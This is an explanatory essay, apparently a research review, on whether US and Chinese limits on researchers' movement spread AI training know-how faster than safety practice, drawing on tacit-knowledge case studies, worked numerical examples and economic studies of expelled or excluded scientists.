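# Does restricting the movement of researchers spread technical know-how faster than safety practice?

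## What is being restricted, and what kinds of knowledge people carry

A mobility restriction is a rule or practice that limits researchers' entry, exit, employment or collaboration across borders. The United States and China both restrict scientists in fields with military uses, and both now restrict people who work on artificial intelligence (AI). The usual aim is to keep valuable knowledge from a rival. But restrictions also redirect people, who take their skills and habits with them when they change countries.

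A Chinese citizen might finish a doctorate in machine learning at an American university, work for two years at an AI company in California, and then be unable to keep her visa. She could join a company in Hangzhou, a university in Singapore, or her old employer's office in London. She knows a good deal about how to build a large model. She may also know how her old company tested models before release, who could delay a launch, and what the staff did when a test went badly. The worry is that her new colleagues will pick up the first kind of knowledge but not the second, so more laboratories will be able to build powerful systems but few will know how to test, secure and run them safely.

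### Limits on entry and exit

The main American limit on the entry of Chinese researchers is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020. It suspends student (F) and exchange (J) visas above undergraduate level for Chinese citizens with certain ties to any organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", Beijing's effort to put civilian and foreign technology to military use. Past study at such an organisation is enough. The White House (2020) justified the order by describing some Chinese students as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment (Burke, 2021), reports that the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas by autumn 2020. Burke mainly objects that the test applies to the institution rather than the person, and that all or nearly all major Chinese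 universities have some part in military-civil fusion.

The proclamation remains in effect until a president terminates it, according to BAL's *Proclamation issued to restrict entry of certain Chinese nationals* (2020). Its reach may have grown since 10 June 2026, when the Department of Defense published a list of 188 "Chinese military companies" that includes Alibaba and Baidu. In *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials*, the law firm Chodorow Law Offices forecasts that applicants who have worked for a listed company may now be denied visas. Alibaba is suing over its listing.

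A second American measure is a $100,000 charge on new petitions for the H-1B, the visa US employers use to hire skilled foreigners for several years. A proclamation imposed it in September 2025; employers had previously paid roughly $2,000 to $5,000. The State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* limits the charge to petitions filed after 21 September 2025. According to Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, it generally does not apply to standard renewals or to foreigners already in the country on student visas. The researcher above could therefore have moved from her doctorate to her Californian job without her employer paying the charge, but a company hiring her from a laboratory in Zurich would have had to pay it.

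Courts have disagreed about the fee. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in late 2025. The appeal there reached oral argument in March 2026 (Fisher Phillips, *Federal Judge Strikes Down Trump's $100K H-1B Fee*). In June a Boston judge, Leo Sorokin, sided with 20 states and struck the fee down as a tax that Congress had not authorised (Michigan Public, 2026, *Federal judge strikes down Trump's $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas*). In July the appeals court in Boston refused the administration's request to suspend his order (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). A Californian judge has also vacated the agencies' implementing policies (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). President Trump nevertheless extended the order in September 2026, to 21 September 2027 (Kang, 2026, *H-1B visa 100k fee*), although the Boston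 ruling still blocked it and the appeal was pending.

The administration is also trying to reach the same result by regulation. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), proposed in August, would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts against the annual H-1B cap, including petitions for people with advanced American degrees. Universities and non-profit research bodies are generally exempt from the cap, so if the rule becomes final, the cost will fall mostly on companies, which now have most of the know-how for training very large models.

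Some rules could limit how long researchers already in the country can stay. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a four-year limit on most student and scholar stays, which is less time than many doctorates take. The Biden administration withdrew the proposal. A later rule again fixed the length of student and exchange stays, but a federal judge paused it on 14 September 2026. The University at Buffalo told visa-holders in *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause* that their status had not changed.

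None of these measures controls where an excluded researcher goes next, which could be a third country rather than home. Zwetsloot (2020), in *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition*, argued that American limits on Chinese talent would generally fail to stop technology transfer unless allies joined in, because other countries compete for the same people. In the 2017–18 academic year, the United States hosted about 363,000 Chinese students, while Australia hosted 135,000 and Britain 103,000.

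China mainly restricts researchers from leaving, and there is much less public evidence about its restrictions than about the American ones, which are published and can be challenged in court. Outsiders know of the Chinese measures through journalists and their unnamed sources. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such trips outright. A May 2026 Bloomberg report, republished by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), described a stricter measure, under which government agencies require some AI specialists at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any travel abroad. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry responded to requests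 for comment. It is unclear how many employees the requirement covers, or in which roles.

Beijing had long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives at state firms. It now also restricts people at private companies, and chooses whom to restrict by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer. Some private-sector engineers already had to report foreign trips, but they did not always need permission first. Bloomberg also raised the possibility that engineers with international ambitions might leave earlier in their careers. They would then take less know-how with them.

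Both countries' rules can apply to the same person. An Alibaba researcher who wants to spend a year at an American university may need Chinese approval to go and then fail the American test because of her employer.

### Limits on employment and collaboration

Other rules restrict a researcher's work without restricting her movement. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued export controls on advanced chips, with a clause that covers "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and anyone inside the United States). They need a licence to support the making of advanced chips at certain plants in China. The department revised the clause in October 2023, mainly to exempt individuals who work for companies with headquarters in the United States or allied countries. The clause has no expiry date. It has the opposite effect to a visa ban, because it pulls people with American ties out of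 Chinese plants, along with whatever they knew about making chips or running a plant carefully.

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A chip designer in California who wants to put a Chinese engineer on a controlled project must first apply for a licence. Burke found that waiting times had grown from a few weeks to between six and eight months by 2021, and that officials reviewed many applications with a presumption of denial. In April 2020 the Commerce Department abolished an exemption for civilian users that had spared companies from applying for many Chinese employees. Chinese nationals accounted for nearly half of all approved deemed exports between 2015 and 2019.

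The basic rule is always in force and covers collaboration as well as hiring, since a conversation with a visiting scientist can release technology just as a job can. Day to day, it means that people in the same building have access to different knowledge. The Chinese engineer may work down the corridor from the project but never attend its meetings, so if she later goes home, she takes less of both kinds of knowledge with her. The export regulations don't exempt safety work as such. They define the "production" of a controlled item to include inspection, testing and quality assurance, so unpublished know-how about testing a controlled chip can need a licence too.

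Prosecution can also discourage collaboration where no rule forbids it. The Department of Justice began its China Initiative in 2018, citing espionage, and charged more than two dozen academics under it, according to TIME. The department ended the programme in February 2022, but prosecutors can still charge scientists under ordinary law, for instance for hiding foreign funding on a grant application.

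### Why published research largely escapes export control

American export law generally does not cover technology that its owner has published. A 1985 presidential directive, National Security Decision Directive 189, also protects "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Burke concludes that the directive exempts most university research, so the burden of deemed-export rules falls largely on private companies. A bipartisan Senate investigation recommended that the government consider updating the exemption.

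A paper on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, along with its published code, is generally as available in Shanghai as in San Francisco. Researchers abroad can read it without a visa or a visiting expert. The same is true of most published work on how to train models. Any difference in how fast safety knowledge and training knowledge spread must therefore come largely from what is unpublished, or from what readers are able and willing to do with what they read.

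The exclusion has two limits. First, companies do much of the most advanced AI work, and they may keep a testing method private for commercial reasons or because the details would help an attacker. Second, the exclusion protects only information and gives people no rights. Under Proclamation 10043, an official can refuse a student whose entire thesis will appear in open journals. She can still read her would-be supervisor's published work, but she loses the years of working with him.

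### Capability know-how and safety practice

Capability know-how is knowledge of how to build or improve a powerful technology. In AI it covers how to prepare data, train at scale and run large systems. Part of it is codified knowledge, which people can pass on in papers, code, manuals or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The rest is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people mostly learn by working with someone who has it. For example, if a model's error rate suddenly jumps three weeks into a training run, the manual may list ten possible causes, but an engineer who has sat through several such runs looks at the error curve, suspects a bad batch of data and restarts from a saved copy of the model.

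Safety practice has three parts. The first is technique, such as a filter that screens users' requests for help making a pathogen. The second is evaluation, such as giving a model a task inside a sealed-off computer system and watching whether it breaks the rules to finish. The third is an organisation's habits of caution and security. The core of these habits is safety culture, which consists of the routines, incentives and authority to stop work. A company shows its safety culture when a failed test delays a release, and when a specific person can insist on the delay even if the sales department objects.

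Filters and sets of test questions can be sent across a border as files, although it takes experience to judge whether one alarming test result is a fluke. A researcher who moves to a company in Hangzhou can describe how her old employer used the authority to stop a launch, but she cannot stop one herself unless her new managers give her that authority. She can, however, fix a failing training run in her first week if the company has the chips.

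Where researchers go therefore matters as much as who they are. Pavithran reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, has moved to expand in India as American visa rules change, and Burke cites research showing that American multinationals shift research abroad when they cannot hire enough skilled foreigners at home. A researcher who moves to her employer's foreign office stays under the same release rules and chain of command, unlike one who joins a rival start-up, but a count of people who left the United States would include both.

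Organisational habits do sometimes cross borders. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief in favour of open exchange, notes that China modelled its national science foundation directly on the American one. It also credits academic exchange with steering Chinese science towards open publication and international benchmarks. The example is encouraging, but a funding agency is quite different from a safety culture, because its structure is written down and the Chinese government wanted to copy it. The brief also warns that when collaboration stops, research can move into closed settings with different norms and limited oversight. That is close to the central worry about AI, though the brief makes the point in general terms and does not measure the effect.

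Some knowledge is both technical know-how and safety practice. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. The developers then adjust the first model until its answers score well. They use the method to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes models far more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of its 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A laboratory might therefore adopt the method purely to win customers. If a researcher counts every such laboratory as an adopter of safety practice, safety will seem to spread as fast as capability, because the method counts as both. The adoption of practices that slow a company down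 or lose it sales, such as delaying a release after a bad test, is better evidence that safety practice is spreading.

### What "faster" can mean

In the simplest sense, a method spreads faster if less time passes between its first use in one place and its first use in another. "Faster" can also mean that a larger share of organisations have adopted the method by a given date. A method can spread fast by the first measure and slowly by the second, for example if one laboratory copies a safety test within a month but the other nine never do.

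Neither meaning says anything about what the restriction caused. For that, one has to compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under free movement a foreign laboratory picks up a new training method after 12 months and the matching safety tests after 18. Under a restriction the lags become 14 and 30 months. Capability know-how arrives first in both cases, and the restriction has slowed it. But the gap has grown from 6 months to 16, so the restriction accounts for 10 months of it:

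(30 − 14) − (18 − 12) = 10.

Someone who saw only the scenario with restrictions would find a 16-month gap and might blame all of it on the visa rules.

A stronger claim is that restrictions speed up the spread of capability know-how in absolute terms, so that what would have taken 12 months takes 9. A widening gap between the spread of know-how and the spread of safety practice does not establish this. The Quincy Institute comes close to the stronger claim, arguing that shrinking access to American training has led China to work harder at attracting returnees (researchers who trained or worked abroad and then moved home) and at improving its own laboratories, "potentially compressing the learning curve" that American officials want to slow.

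The kinds of evidence on the subject differ in which of these quantities they can measure.

| Kind of evidence | Time lag | Share adopted | Change caused by a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, and experiments on tacit knowledge | Suggests which kind should be slower | No | Suggests a direction, not a size |
| Statistical studies of displaced scientists | Yes, from dated papers and patents | Sometimes | Yes, given a good comparison group |
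| Industrial transfer programmes | Yes | Yes, across firms | Can isolate the effect of training, though not of a travel rule |
| Case histories, including nuclear weapon safety | Yes, for one case at a time | No | Only by argument |
| Safety records in other restricted industries | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely, since much else changes at once |
| Data on AI researchers and laboratories | Yes, for published methods | Yes, for visible practices | Not without a comparison group |
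| Researchers' own testimony | Roughly | No | Only what people believe they would have done |

Capability know-how also leaves more traces than safety practice. A new model comes with a release date and test scores, and a displaced chemist's influence may show up in patents, but a quietly postponed launch usually leaves no public record. Studies that rely on papers, patents and products therefore tend to miss some of the safety practice that did cross a border, and can make the gap between the two look wider than it is.

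## Theories of why safety practice might travel more slowly than technical skill

Published papers cross borders easily, so theories of slow transfer concentrate on what papers leave out, such as tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who developed that idea, escaped from Berlin to Manchester around the time Hitler took power, as Frank recounts in *Cohorting, Networking, Bonding*. The classic work on tacit knowledge explains why any skill might travel slowly, but further arguments are needed to explain why safety practice would travel more slowly than capability know-how.

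### Skill that papers leave out

Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance through many small movements that she usually can't describe, and she rides worse if she concentrates on them. A teacher can break the skill into steps, but the pupil still has to discover how to put them together. Polanyi thought the same was true of expert judgement. Medical students can memorise symptoms from a textbook, but they learn to recognise the disease in a patient only by practising under a teacher. Someone who has to decide whether an alarming test result is a fluke is in much the same position as the student.

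*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how one such skill, building a TEA laser, spread between laboratories. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins, a British sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later the staff of the North American laboratories they had learned from.

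None of the interviewees had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. All those who succeeded had been in touch with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Two had tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. But someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

Often the experts didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a builder with only a circuit diagram, who would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) would be too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Experts could also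 be too strict. One laboratory failed to machine its electrodes to the exact curves that its source had supplied, but another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly into shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins mapped twelve transfers of the technique, and only four involved a long stay at another laboratory. The rest relied on visits and telephone calls, often repeated after a first attempt failed. Continuing contact can therefore provide much of the help that a move would. If a visa rule sends a researcher home and she loses touch with her old colleagues, she can't call them when her first attempt fails.

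Collins used lasers as an illustration and called the group he studied untypical of science, partly because the field was so new that few people had learned its tacit skills in training.

### Copying the atomic bomb

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that if weapon design stopped for long enough, the last designers would die without successors and a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they describe interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, who said that a new designer took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and had given up. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist,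 applies similar reasoning to complex safety devices on nuclear weapons.

Some of this testimony came from people who were fighting a ban on nuclear tests, which were how they learned their trade. The history of attempts to copy the bomb is better evidence. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists trying to copy it still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and they took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain began its own copy in 1947 and took five years, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and some had helped write a manual from memory.

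Tacit knowledge accounts for only part of those delays. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, and the British project struggled to get skilled staff released from other work. The Soviet Union, working only from documents, copied the bomb faster than Britain, which had people who had helped build the original. Stalin gave the Soviet project very high priority, which seems to have made up for the lack of personal contact.

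The British also changed the design for safety. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon, so they planned to finish the assembly in flight. They then worried that the bomb might accidentally start a chain reaction during assembly, and in September 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, changed the design of the core. This is a single case between close allies, but the British were more cautious with the borrowed design than the Americans who invented it.

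### What an organisation is able to take in

A skilled newcomer also needs colleagues who can use what she knows. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cited an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned another language, Pascal. Firms gain this kind of background knowledge partly as a by-product of their own research.

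A firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees can absorb. One well-informed person can follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. Hiring doesn't solve this quickly, because a new recruit first has to learn how the firm works, and much of that knowledge is tacit.

Cohen and Levinthal also described an extreme case they called "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lack the absorptive capacity to notice the signs that it should start again, and catching up grows more expensive because learning builds on earlier learning.

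They wrote about commercial innovation, and applying their argument to safety takes a further step. Suppose a company in Hangzhou regularly trains large models and hires a returnee from California. Its engineers will understand her advice about a failing training run, and they can learn a lot from a published paper on training. If nobody at the company has ever tested a model for dangerous abilities, she may struggle to explain why her old employer's tests mattered, and the staff may not read the papers on the subject. A company that already had a good testing team could absorb both kinds of knowledge.

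### Why capability might outrun safety

Employers mostly pay for capability. A company that recruits from a leading foreign laboratory probably wants better models, so it will ask its recruit how to build them. Collins found that the questions people asked made a large difference to what they learned. Some of the scientists he studied would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, because they were competing. They could seem open while the visitor missed whatever he hadn't thought to ask about. A returnee who wants to be helpful might pass on just as little about safety if her colleagues only ask about training models.

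A second argument is that culture belongs to organisations. Collins later came to a similar view of some tacit knowledge. Taber (2013), reviewing his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, describes his claim that society holds an important form of it collectively and individuals draw on it. On this view, a researcher who leaves a careful laboratory remembers its habits but can't take them with her. But much the same is true of technical skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi's weapon designers relied on one another's judgement, and no design went into production without intensive peer review. So the collective nature of culture can't by itself explain why safety practice would travel more slowly than technical skill. Much depends on whether the new employer wants to rebuild the habits. Organisations can learn new habits when they want to, as some industrial training programmes have shown by measurably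 changing how firms were managed.

Regulators and insurers also stay behind. Suppose the returnee's old company ran a test partly because its insurer required it and partly because a regulator could ask to see the result. Neither can require the test at her new employer, so if she ran it because she had to, she may stop. But the destination may have strict rules of its own, and if the old rules were weak, leaving them makes little difference.

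Finally, it is easier to tell whether a technical skill has been copied correctly than whether a safety practice has. Collins could treat a transfer as successful when the laser worked, and a builder who missed an important detail found out when it didn't and could ask for help. A laboratory that copies a safety test badly may get a reassuring result and never learn of the mistake. People who copy safety practice learn most about their errors from accidents, and they get fewer chances to correct them than engineers who copy a training method, because a bad training method produces a bad model.

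### Why it might not

The simplest objection is that researchers who move carry both technical skill and safety practice with them. According to HYLE's biography of Polanyi, he held that scientists learn their trade as apprentices once did, by watching and imitating a master. An apprentice who can't say what makes the master good will tend to copy the whole manner of working, including the caution. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi counted inherited practices and implied values as tacit knowledge, along with technique. The British bomb project is consistent with this, though its engineers may have arrived at their caution on their own. The argument is stronger for a researcher who spent years in a careful team than for one who only worked near one.

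Another objection is that laboratories often publish safety tools freely. Laboratories have less reason to hide these tools, since a rival that copies a test for dangerous behaviour doesn't get a better product from it. Competitive secrecy should therefore slow the spread of capability more than the spread of safety practice. A member of the Canadian laser laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove its authors did the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it.

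But even detailed publication may leave readers needing help. One later article on the laser included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Before following it, an American laboratory telephoned the authors to check the measurements, and changed the material of its electrodes as a result. Users of a published safety test may need to make a similar call. They also have to care enough about the test to call, which is again a problem of absorptive capacity.

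A researcher driven out of a country may also come to value caution more. Someone who lost her job because a government suspected her might be slower to hand powerful technology to another government. But a newcomer who depends on her employer for a job, and perhaps for a visa, has good reason not to insist on delaying a launch. We can't tell from the theory which effect is larger.

### Four rival hypotheses

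These arguments support four hypotheses about what happens when a state restricts researchers' movement. Each is about the change the restriction causes, not just which kind of knowledge arrives first.

| Hypothesis | What should happen under a restriction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability faster | Capability know-how gains on safety practice | Organisations that hire displaced researchers take up costly safety practices as readily as training methods |
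| Both together | Both change in about the same proportion | The same displaced researchers repeatedly pass on one kind and not the other |
| Safety faster | Safety practice gains on capability know-how | Organisations take up their recruits' training methods but go on releasing models without the tests those recruits used to run |
| Neither depends much on movers | Gaining or losing researchers changes little | Organisations that gain displaced researchers pull clearly ahead of similar ones that don't, in either kind of knowledge |

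"Costly" in the first row rules out methods that also improve the product, such as training on human feedback.

At first sight, Collins's study suggests that researchers who move matter a good deal, while the history of the bomb suggests they matter little. The laser builders Collins studied couldn't manage without personal contact. Most nuclear states built their weapons without much personal contact with an earlier programme, and MacKenzie's chapter reports that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where aspiring nuclear states would find their workforce if they were not hiring unemployed Soviet weapon scientists.

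The difference in resources helps reconcile the two histories. A TEA laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and a small university group that failed to build one might give up, whereas the Soviet Union mobilised whole industries. A state that wants something badly enough can make up for a lack of contact through its own effort and keep trying until it succeeds.

A government willing to spend almost any amount to reinvent a weapon, or a method of training large models, might spend very little to reinvent the safety checks that slowed its rivals down. If so, researchers who move between countries could matter little for capability but a good deal for safety, and cutting off contact would set safety back while leaving capability roughly where it was.

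### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on where each kind of knowledge comes from. Suppose a country gains 10 units of capability know-how a year, with 2 from returnees, 1 from contact abroad, and 7 from published papers and its own work. It also gains 8 units of safety practice a year, with 1 from returnees, 5 from contact abroad, and 2 from published papers and its own work. The two kinds of unit have no common scale, so only the percentage changes are comparable.

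A foreign government then imposes a restriction. If researchers already abroad come home as a result, the returnee part doubles and contact halves. If the restriction instead keeps people from going abroad, contact also halves, but the returnee part falls to zero.

| | Returnees | Contact | Papers and own work | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, no restriction | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 | |
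| Safety, no restriction | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | |
| Capability, researchers come home | 4 | 0.5 | 7 | 11.5 | +15% |
| Safety, researchers come home | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 6.5 | −19% |
| Capability, researchers never leave | 0 | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | −25% |
| Safety, researchers never leave | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | −44% |

Safety does worse than capability in both versions, but capability grows in absolute terms only when researchers come home. If they never leave, the restriction slows capability, presumably as intended, but slows safety more.

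Both versions could describe the same policy at different times. Suppose the restriction sends people home for five years, after which hardly anyone is left abroad to return. The country gains 7.5 extra units of capability over those five years. That advantage then shrinks by 2.5 units a year and is gone after three more years. By then the country has also missed out on 18 of the 64 units of safety practice it would have gained without the restriction. Analysts would conclude that the restriction had backfired on capability if they studied only the first five years, but that it was working if they studied only the later years.

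The result is sensitive to how much safety practice returnees bring. Raise that part from 1 to 3, which makes the safety baseline 10, and let researchers come home again. Safety practice now rises to 6 + 2.5 + 2 = 10.5, a gain of 5%. The general rule for this version is

change = returnee part − ½ × contact part.

If contact provides 5 units, safety falls when returnees normally bring less than 2.5 units and rises when they bring more. People who carry both kinds of knowledge home could therefore turn a loss of safety into a gain, although capability still grows faster, at 15%.

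The split between contact and published work matters just as much. If laboratories publish most of their safety tools, a fairer division of the original 8 units might be 1 from returnees, 1 from contact and 6 from papers and the country's own work. Safety practice would then rise by about 6%, to 8.5 units, when researchers come home. The large fall in the first calculation came from assuming that most safety practice depends on talking to people abroad.

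The calculation also assumes that the contributions of the three sources can be added together, and Cohen and Levinthal's work gives a reason to doubt that. A returnee who understands safety testing may help her colleagues make sense of papers they had ignored. In the original example, the country gets 2 units of safety practice from papers and its own work. If the extra returnees raised that to 3.5, the total would return to 8 and the loss would disappear. But if no manager gives the returnees any authority over testing, their knowledge may add nothing, and doubling their number wouldn't help.

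## Statistical studies of scientists who were expelled, excluded or cut off

The laser and the atomic bomb are single cases, and it is hard to know how typical they are. Economists have followed much larger groups of scientists through purges, quota laws and wars. They count papers, patents, citations or jobs, and none of the studies below measures safety, ethics or security practice. A patent for a safety valve counts the same as one for an explosive. The evidence therefore bears only on what happens to technical know-how when a state expels scientists, shuts them out or cuts them off.

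### How a natural experiment works

Economists can't expel researchers at random, so they study cases where a law or a war hit some fields, firms or departments much harder than others for reasons unrelated to the promise of their research. They measure how much the hard-hit group changed and subtract the change in a similar group that escaped. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. The earlier example with lags of 12 and 18 months used the same subtraction to isolate the effect of the restriction.

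On 7 April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. It extended the purge to Austria after annexing it in 1938. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) traced all 535 chemistry professors and postdoctoral fellows at German and Austrian universities. The regime dismissed 93 of them, 26 of whom later worked in the United States.

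The economists then looked at 166 classes of American patents in which these German and Austrian chemists had been active. At least one émigré held a patent in 60 of the classes, and only the other chemists did in the remaining 106. The economists counted the patents that American inventors received in each class, excluding the émigrés' own.

| American patents per class and year | Before the dismissals | Afterwards | Change |
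|---|---|---|---|
| Émigrés' classes | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| Other classes | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The two changes differ by 107.8 patents. Once the economists allowed for foreign inventors' activity, the age of each class and agreements between firms to pool their patents, the difference fell to 75.4, or 31% of the average in the comparison classes.

The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the shock. Economists can't observe that, so they check whether the groups moved in parallel before it. These groups roughly did, but when the economists let each class continue its own earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates became too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

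The émigrés may also have picked American fields that were about to boom anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, before exile could have influenced their choice of field. The estimate rose to 71%. Part of the increase may be statistical noise, but it also fits historians' accounts of émigrés who had to settle for weaker fields. Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

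### Expulsion

American chemistry gained slowly from the émigrés, with most of the effect coming more than five years after the dismissals. The extra patents came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors already working in those fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' co-inventors became especially active after 1940, and the effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the émigrés themselves were retiring.

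All these findings are based on 26 émigrés, only 13 of whom held American patents. The economists chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent, whereas the émigré physicists who worked on the atomic bomb often produced secret knowledge. As many of the dismissed chemists found work in Britain as in the United States, and smaller numbers went to Latin America, Palestine, Turkey, Scandinavia, Switzerland, France, Canada and the Low Countries.

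Fabian Waldinger, one of the three economists, also studied what Germany lost, by comparing university science departments that lost many scientists with departments that lost few or none. All of them were under Nazi rule, so the comparison excludes the regime's effects on German science as a whole. Research output fell sharply in departments that had dismissed people, and it stayed low because they could not hire replacements as good as the scientists they had expelled. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that losing good colleagues in the same department did not make the remaining professors less productive, although the quality of their co-authors, wherever they worked, mattered a great deal.

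Doctoral students did suffer when their departments lost good professors. Waldinger's explanation is that students depend on the people nearby because they don't yet have a network outside the university. This matters for present policy because Proclamation 10043 mainly affects graduate students and visiting scholars. If his result carries over, a student turned away by the United States loses more by missing a strong department than an established professor would. The professor would lose more than the student when a collaboration ends.

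In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger later compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing a tenth of a department's researchers did more harm than losing a tenth of its laboratories, which is consistent with the idea that much of a department's knowledge is tacit.

### Quotas that kept scientists out

The United States passed quota laws in 1921 and 1924 to reduce immigration from eastern and southern Europe. The second law capped yearly immigration from each country at 2% of the number of its people living in the United States at the 1890 census, which was taken before most immigrants from those regions had come. Both laws exempted professors and students.

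Even so, the number of scientists arriving from the two regions fell sharply. Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, used a directory of about 82,000 American scientists to work out when each foreign-born scientist had arrived. They estimate that American science had lost 1,164 eastern and southern Europeans by 1956, or about 38 a year. Some were industrial scientists, who had no exemption, but about 670 would have come as students, whom the law still admitted, so declaring a nationality unwelcome seems to have deterred people the government did not intend to exclude.

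The estimate assumes that, without the quotas, arrivals from these regions would have kept pace with arrivals from northern and western Europe. Northern and western Europe includes Germany, whose refugees in the 1930s could inflate the estimate, although eastern European scientists also had strong reasons to flee.

To measure the effect on invention, the economists sorted the physical sciences into 646 fields according to the words scientists used to describe their work. They counted 332 fields as affected because scientists based in eastern and southern Europe had been publishing in them before the quotas, and used the other 314 as the comparison. After 1924, American scientists produced 29% fewer patents in the affected fields than expected from the comparison. In fields where most of the earlier authors had been eastern or southern European, the shortfall was 51%. These losses are relative,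 since patenting rose in both groups. American scientists in the directory patented about five times as much per year in the affected fields after the quotas as before, but more than nine times as much in the others.

The missing immigrants would have filed only about 6% of the missing patents themselves. Most of the loss came from scientists born in the United States. Those already working in the affected fields patented about 10% less than their peers in other fields, so the loss of people to learn from outweighed any gain from having fewer rivals. The case of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős shows how this can happen. The United States refused him re-entry in 1954 and kept him out until 1963. American scientists made up 60% of his new co-authors before the refusal and 24% during his exile.

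Canada is a useful comparison because it did not adopt the quotas. Canadian patenting in the same fields held up but did not rise sharply, so the fields were not simply in decline, and Canada gained relative to the United States mainly because the United States did worse. Some of the scientists went to Palestine, where average yearly arrivals of Jewish scientists born in eastern and southern Europe rose from 1.4 in the 1910s to 8.8 in the early 1920s, and several helped to build universities there. It is hard to say how much of that rise the quotas caused, since it began before the stricter law of 1924 and the 1910s included a world war.

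### Jobs that followed the workers

A company that can't get a visa for an engineer may hire someone abroad instead. Glennon (2019), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, tested this on 2,263 American multinationals. In the 2004 fiscal year, the annual cap on new H-1B visas for private employers fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Before the cut, employment at foreign offices had followed similar paths at firms that relied heavily on the visa and firms that did not apply for it. Afterwards, it grew 27% more at the firms that had relied heavily on the visa. China, India and Canada received most of the new jobs.

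Glennon's second test largely answers the objection that firms seeking many H-1B workers might have been about to expand abroad anyway. In April 2007 and April 2008, employers filed so many petitions within days that the government distributed the capped visas by lottery, so luck decided part of each firm's shortfall. The unlucky firms expanded more abroad. NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a summary of the research, puts the effect at about 0.3 foreign jobs for each H-1B position a firm couldn't fill. In a 2020 version of the paper, Glennon estimated 0.4 foreign hires per visa rejection for the average multinational and 0.9 for the most globalised. Research-intensive jobs moved most.

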